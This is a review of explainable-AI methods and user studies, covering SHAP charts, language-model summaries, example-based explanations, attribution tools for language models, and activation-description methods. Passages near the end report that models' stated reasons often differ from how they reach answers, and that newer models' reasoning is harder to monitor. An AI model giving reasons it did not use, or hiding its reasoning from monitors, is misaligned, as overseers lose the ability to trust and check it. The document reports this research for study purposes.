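These results support the theory for mazes, where anyone can prove an answer right by tracing an unbroken path to the exit, but studying a SHAP chart, however closely, cannot prove that a loan refusal was justified. The blue line is also an unrealistic aid, because a program that can detect an illegal path could withhold the recommendation.

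The theory does fit the Siemens factory, where a worker could inspect the highlighted component at a glance. A bank could make checking easier by linking each bar in a chart to the underlying record. An officer who clicked on "late payments: 3" would see the dates and could find out whether one of the payments was for a disputed bill. The officer could then check the data behind the prediction, though not the weight the model gave it.

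### Words and dialogue

For someone who has never seen a waterfall plot, a sentence may be easier to understand than the chart. *Explingo* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to write such sentences. An ordinary SHAP library first computes the attributions. The system then gives the language model a list of each feature's name, value and contribution, along with a few sample texts in the style that users want. A second language model grades the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

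The language model in this arrangement doesn't examine the loan model at all. It rewrites a list of numbers, and the text can depart from them in several ways. The applicant in the first waterfall chart had attributions of −0.3 for income, +0.9 for debt and +1.2 for late payments, all in log-odds. Each of these invented sentences would misreport them:

| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Your late payments raised your risk by 120%." | Treats a change in log-odds as a percentage |
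| "Your debt and late payments decided the result." | Leaves out income, which counted in the applicant's favour |
| "Your late payments show that you struggle to manage money." | Adds a reason that isn't in the attributions |
| "Your risk would fall if you repaid some of your debt." | Turns an attribution into a prediction about a change |

A grader can check the first two sentences against the triples. The last two are harder to catch because they contradict none of the numbers, and they are also the ones a reader would find most natural. Even a perfect summary inherits the choice of baseline and any instability in the attributions, and readers can't see either in its fluent wording. A cautious design would use ordinary software to insert the numbers into the text and keep the chart beside it.

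According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Explingo's texts scored well for accuracy and completeness but were sometimes wordy. The paper also describes XAIStories, a similar system whose stories general users found more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Users also tended to answer objective questions about the model's reasoning much better with the stories than with raw SHAP output. This result is some of the best evidence that words help people understand attributions. However, the stories had no effect on how often people's own decisions agreed with the model's.

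Other experiments have found no improvement in people's decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy, their acceptance of wrong advice or their rejection of correct advice. Showing the analysis in steps instead of all at once made no difference.

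Written explanations may raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In a staged experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy to about 50%, well below the AI's 76%. Adding a written explanation did not improve accuracy further, although confidence rose over the stages. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) cites another result from the same paper, in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing a confidence score. The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the differences among the four types of support were not significant (p = 0.055), so the gap is suggestive at most.

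A written summary can't answer a follow-up question. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that can. The system's dialogue engine interprets the user's question, a separate component computes the explanation, and the engine puts the result into words. Suppose a loan officer asks what would happen if the applicant owed $5,000 less. The engine has to identify this as a question about changing the applicant's debt. The second component then reruns the model with the lower debt and returns the new risk.

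This design suits people who don't know which method answers which question, including many practitioners. Its answers come from querying the model, so they are more reliable than answers a language model guesses from a list of attributions. But the engine can misinterpret the question. If it took "owed less" to mean a lower debt-to-income ratio, it would correctly answer a question the officer hadn't asked. Showing the engine's interpretation of the question above each answer would make such errors easier to notice.

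In Slack and colleagues' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed it was easier to use. These figures measure preference, not whether a conversation with the system helps a nurse reject a wrong prediction.

A system can also ask the user questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of support and found that questions from the AI significantly improved reliance, making participants more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Participants found detailed written reasoning helpful, but it left their reliance fairly stable. Questions may work because they make people think about the case before accepting an answer, much as pricing the apartments first did.

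### Similar cases

A loan officer may find it easier to compare an applicant with three similar past customers than to interpret three bars showing how much each feature influenced the model's decision. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared example-based and feature-based explanations with 26 participants. Examples of similar cases led to better decisions than feature-based explanations, which didn't improve participants' decisions. These results are preliminary because the study was small.

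The choice of examples matters too. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used attributions to choose examples without showing the attributions themselves. Their neural network recognises handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script of southern India. For each numeral, LIME finds the patches of the training images that matter most to the network, and a second method keeps those that matter across many images. The program also makes a typical image of the numeral by taking the median value of every pixel. It then scores each training image N by

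L(N) = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where P is the typical image, each mask Mᵢ keeps one important patch, ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and ρ is a constant. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

Ford and Keane showed 36 of the network's predictions, half of them wrong, to 98 English speakers without expertise in the script. One group saw examples chosen by this method, and the other saw the training images closest to the new image in the network's internal representation.

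| | Nearest images | Feature-guided images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the prediction | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The feature-guided examples helped people reject wrong predictions without making them doubt the right ones. When the network mistakes one numeral for another, the nearest images are often unusual ones that look like the misread image, while typical images make the mismatch obvious.

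The scoring formula doesn't include the image the participant is judging, so the examples show what the predicted numeral normally looks like but little about why the network chose it. Participants may have improved because they learned to read the numerals. Neither group had a plain chart of the numerals beside each prediction, so the experiment can't show how much the attributions contributed. A doctor who already knows what a typical case looks like would probably gain less.

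Loan applications are also harder to compare than numerals. Two applicants can match on income and debt but differ in a way the bank never recorded, and there is no typical image of a defaulter.

### Track records

People without technical training often want to know how accurate a system is before they trust it. Most lay participants in *EUCA* (2021) asked for this figure. But they can't tell from an overall figure which predictions to doubt. Suppose the bank's model is right about 800 of 1,000 past borrowers, or 80%. If 800 of the borrowers have steady jobs and 200 are seasonal workers, the model might be right about 690 of the first group (86%) and only 110 of the second (55%). An officer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to trust the model less for seasonal workers.

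*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but describing how it had performed on past cases similar to the current one improved them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A related experiment, *Beyond Predictions* (2025), illustrates this kind of task. Participants made 40 decisions with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and earned a bonus based on how many they got right.

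The 272 participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on a system more from seeing how it performs than from explanations. For a loan officer, a record of how often the model has been wrong about people like the current applicant is more practical than an attribution.

A record of this kind needs enough similar cases with known outcomes. If the bank has records of only 20 comparable seasonal workers and the model was right about 11 of them, its true accuracy for such workers could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record covers only the applicants it accepted. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar, and that choice can change the figure as much as the choice of baseline changes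 a SHAP chart.

The evidence for showing people a system's track record is also mixed. In *Engaging with AI*, participants who saw a visual display of past performance still tended to follow the system when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the display added complexity without helping people interpret the model. A record of successes can also make people trust the system more, which is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* describes a study in which feedback on whether predictions had come true built more trust than explanations of the model did.

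### Tools without code

A domain expert who wants to explore a model usually needs a programmer to produce charts. DashAI, an open-source program from Chile, lets users train a model and explain it through menus. It offers partial dependence plots, KernelSHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested DashAI with ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. All 20 opened the explanation page and produced and analysed a permutation chart. The success rate was 90% for partial dependence, 80% for KernelSHAP and 90% for comparing the three methods. Each of these tasks combined generating a chart with interpreting it, so the rates don't show how many people read the charts correctly.

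Participants then rated the explanations on eight qualities. The median was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for the other six, including comprehension and trust. Novices tended to be more positive than experts, who more often wanted further detail, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Satisfaction also varied with the audience in a study covered by *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where people standing in for patients were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than physicians were.

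The novices' ratings for accuracy show why satisfaction is a weak measure. They would have to compare a KernelSHAP chart with the model's behaviour to know whether it was accurate, and the study did not separately test whether they could do this. The data scientists who used InterpretML and SHAP also rated their understanding highly while missing most of the planted faults. In Ford and Keane's study, by contrast, feature-guided examples improved people's judgements but not their ratings of helpfulness, trust or satisfaction.

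Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations made the model seem more predictable and increased confidence in it. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations improved predictability or confidence. It does show that most novices can produce these charts without writing code. To test understanding, researchers could give novices the same software and a model with a known fault, then ask them to find the fault or predict how the output would change for a new case.

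## Can these tools explain language models?

The models that DashAI's users explained took a table as input and returned a class, whereas a large language model takes text of any length and may return several paragraphs. People can still apply LIME and SHAP to a language model, but they first have to decide what counts as a feature, which number to explain and how to remove a feature.

### One prompt, phrase by phrase

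Suppose a bank gives a language model this note about an applicant: "Missed three payments; account overdrawn; permanent job." The bank then asks whether a senior officer should review the application, yes or no. The three phrases are the features. The question stays in every version, because without it the model would have nothing to answer. The number to explain is the probability of "yes", which is 0.90 for the full note. (All the figures for this note are invented.)

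| Phrase left out | Probability of "yes" | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "Missed three payments" | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| "Account overdrawn" | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| "Permanent job" | 0.95 | −0.05 |

This method, called leave-one-out, suggests here that nothing in the note mattered much, because either of the two bad signs is enough for a "yes" and deleting only one changes little. If the bank deletes both, the probability falls to 0.10.

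Shapley values avoid this mistake by using every combination of phrases. Suppose the probability is 0.20 for an empty note, 0.90 with either bad sign alone and 0.95 with both, and that adding the job to a bad sign lowers it by 0.05. The attributions are then about +0.38 for each bad sign and −0.07 for the job. Calculating these values takes eight versions of the prompt, compared with four for leave-one-out.

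### Features, numbers and missing words

Single words make poor features in a long prompt because their meaning often depends on their neighbours and there are too many of them. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool for programmers that groups words into larger pieces. Grouping a prompt's 200 tokens (words or parts of words) into eight pieces reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

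When the answer is a yes or no, the natural quantity to explain is its probability, but some services don't reveal it. CafGa (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool designed to explain language models, sends each altered prompt ten times and counts the replies that meet a condition, such as containing "no". If the true probability is 0.90, the typical error from ten replies is about 0.09, large enough to hide every effect in the table above. With 20 groups of words, CafGa's standard limit allows 2,088 altered prompts, or 20,880 replies, so the interactive version takes only as many samples as it can in a reasonable time.

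A long answer has no single probability that a reader would care about, so FeatureSHAP measures how similar the new answer is to the original one. The attributions show how much a piece of the prompt shaped the answer, but not whether it counted for or against anything. Similarity scores can also miss small changes with large consequences. For example, a program that refuses applicants with "more than three" late payments looks almost identical to one that refuses those with "three or more".

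Removing words also causes problems, since deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, but the placeholder itself may affect the model's output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares the two methods on a small model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting randomly chosen words lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.20 on average, while replacing them with a placeholder lowered it by 0.30. Deletion seems safer, at least for this model.

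### FeatureSHAP and programming prompts

FeatureSHAP works in three steps before it calculates Shapley values. First, a splitter cuts the prompt into pieces. For written requests, another language model does this, and the program checks that the pieces join into exactly the original text. For code, a parser splits a function into its opening line and each of its main statements. A modifier then deletes some of the pieces, and a comparator scores the similarity of the outputs. The final attributions are shares that add up to 1.

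Suppose a developer asks for a function that counts vowels and treats capital and small letters alike, and the second requirement gets a share near zero. Vitale and colleagues point out that the model may have ignored the requirement, or might have met it without being asked. The developer has to read the code to find out, but the low share shows which requirement to check.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted irrelevant text into prompts and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. They used four models and two tasks, writing Python functions and summarizing them. Nonsense sentences, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, received an average share of 1% to 5%, compared with 16% to 19% under random scoring.

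A harder version of the test inserted text from another prompt in the same collection. FeatureSHAP gave this text an average share of 0.9% to 3.5%. The researchers also asked GPT-5 mini to estimate the shares by reading each prompt and output, and it gave the inserted text 1.4% to 3.1%. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of the eight comparisons, but the two methods' results were close. GPT-5 mini never ran the model it was explaining, so a plausible guess can nearly pass this test. The test also doesn't check whether the high shares go to the right pieces.

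An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the inserted text was irrelevant. "Missed three payments" hardly changed the answer to the bank's question because "account overdrawn" was there too. A requirement borrowed from a similar task might also duplicate something in the prompt, though a nonsense sentence is unlikely to.

Vitale and colleagues then showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network, mostly students, with seven from industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important. Participants could answer only from their own sense of what should matter, so their faithfulness ratings measure plausibility. The study did not test whether highlighting helped people find bugs. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted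 requirements well and neglected the others.

### Letting people choose the pieces

CafGa lets users choose how to group the words in a text. In Boyle and colleagues' example, a model advises against a restaurant for a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare. The user starts with whole sentences as groups, and the two that contain these facts get the highest attributions. The user then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, and these also get high attributions.

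CafGa scores the fidelity of each grouping with deletion and adding-back tests like those in the study of eight Shapley variants. Splitting the sentences raised the score from 0.77 to 0.96. The user in the example concludes that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the attributions show only that both facts affected the answer, not that the model connected them. A better test would be to change the review so that the restaurant also serves well-done steak and see whether the advice changes.

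Ten people made explanations with CafGa, six of whom had machine-learning experience. The four novices found it harder to use, rating its ease of use 3.0 out of 7 while the others rated it 5.0, but they rated its help in understanding the model slightly higher, at 6.3 compared with 5.8. Four people who work with AI then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. MExGen starts with large pieces and subdivides the most important ones. The four judged the human-made explanation the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

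This is encouraging evidence that people cut text in more sensible places than programs do. But there were few judges, and they chose the explanation they found most helpful without using it to predict an answer or catch a mistake. A user who can redraw the groups can also keep redrawing them until the chart looks right. The fidelity score offers some protection if the user pays attention to it.

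### Models that return only a decision

A new kind of language model makes attribution easier. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a "decision model" that takes a text and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer, without generating text. Several companies soon released open versions. Delaunay tested leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP on four of them.

In the clearest test, Delaunay told the models to classify a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a model followed this instruction, the code words were known to have caused its decision. The table shows the share of these code words that each method ranked at the top.

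| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Leave-one-out fails here for the same reason as in the bank's note, so that result is credible. The exact percentages are less certain, because the rates at which the models obeyed imply at least 67 usable tests of the either-of-two rule and the results cover only 28.

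Because Shapley's rule splits interactions evenly, KernelSHAP's attributions can't show whether one word is enough or both are necessary. Delaunay therefore also measured how pairs of words interact. These measurements identified the either-of-two rule every time in log-odds, compared with 82% of the time in probabilities. Log-odds still reflect a second piece of evidence when the probability is already close to 1.

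The results were less clear for ordinary text. Delaunay generated emergency-room notes in which particular sentences determined how urgent the case was. For the smallest model, only about half of the top-ranked words fell in those sentences, compared with a third for a random ranking. In one note, the patient had been having a seizure for over five minutes and had dangerously low blood pressure. KernelSHAP gave +0.27 to "seizing" and +0.22 to "emergency", a word that appeared only because the patient had come to the emergency department. The model's answer was right, but a triage nurse would see that "emergency" is a bad reason for it, since people with sprained ankles go to the emergency department too.

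These models have a speed advantage, though probably a smaller one than Delaunay reports. The paper gives a time of 1.3 to 3.2 seconds for an explanation based on 512 altered texts. But its fastest model handled at most 40 requests per second, so 512 requests would take about 13 seconds, or about seven if the program skips the 45% that may be repeats. A conventional model that writes out its reasoning for each request would need about 40 minutes.

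The "confidence" figure that these models return with their probabilities is easy to misread, because it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not how often the model is right. In one example, the model gave a patient a 90% probability of needing immediate care, with a confidence of 63%. Adding a second question to the same request changed 12% of the smallest model's yes-or-no answers, so an explanation applies only to the exact request used to produce it.

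### Attributions, stated reasons and internal activity

A language model can also state its reasons, and researchers can now translate some of its internal activity into words. For the bank's note, a loan officer might see the following (the last two entries are invented as well):

| Evidence | Example | What the officer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Missed payments +0.38, overdrawn account +0.38, job −0.07 | Which parts of the note the answer depended on |
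| Stated reason | "The missed payments suggest a risk of default." | What argument to check against the file |
| Translated activity | "A struggling borrower; possibly a test question" | What else may have influenced the answer |

A model's stated reasons are the easiest explanations to get and the only ones in the form of an argument. A doctor can judge whether the argument is medically sound, which is useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. But Delaunay cites research finding that the reasons models give are often plausible without reflecting how the models reached their answers. In a small part of the audit, a conventional model named the words it said were behind its triage decisions, and 53% of them were in the sentences that mattered, compared with 48% to 57% for the decision models' attributions. The model could therefore point to sensible evidence about as well as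 the attributions did, but this doesn't show that it had used that evidence.

Written reasoning may also be getting less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

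*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. Activations are lists of numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction receive a higher reward. After training, the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

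That reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked them in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. An early version of the model also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before any Russian appeared, which led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply.

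The descriptions also include made-up details. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. A domain expert could use such a description as a lead, much as the clinician used the suspicious weight for "brain bleed", but not as a finding. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital or bank using a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

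Attributions need no such access, and an officer can use the same approach to test a stated reason. If the stated reason is the missed payments, the officer can delete them from the note and run the model again. The probability of "yes" stays at 0.85, but this doesn't refute the stated reason, because a note that contains only the missed payments gives 0.90, against 0.20 for an empty one. The missed payments were enough for a "yes" on their own, and so was the overdrawn account, which the stated reason left out.
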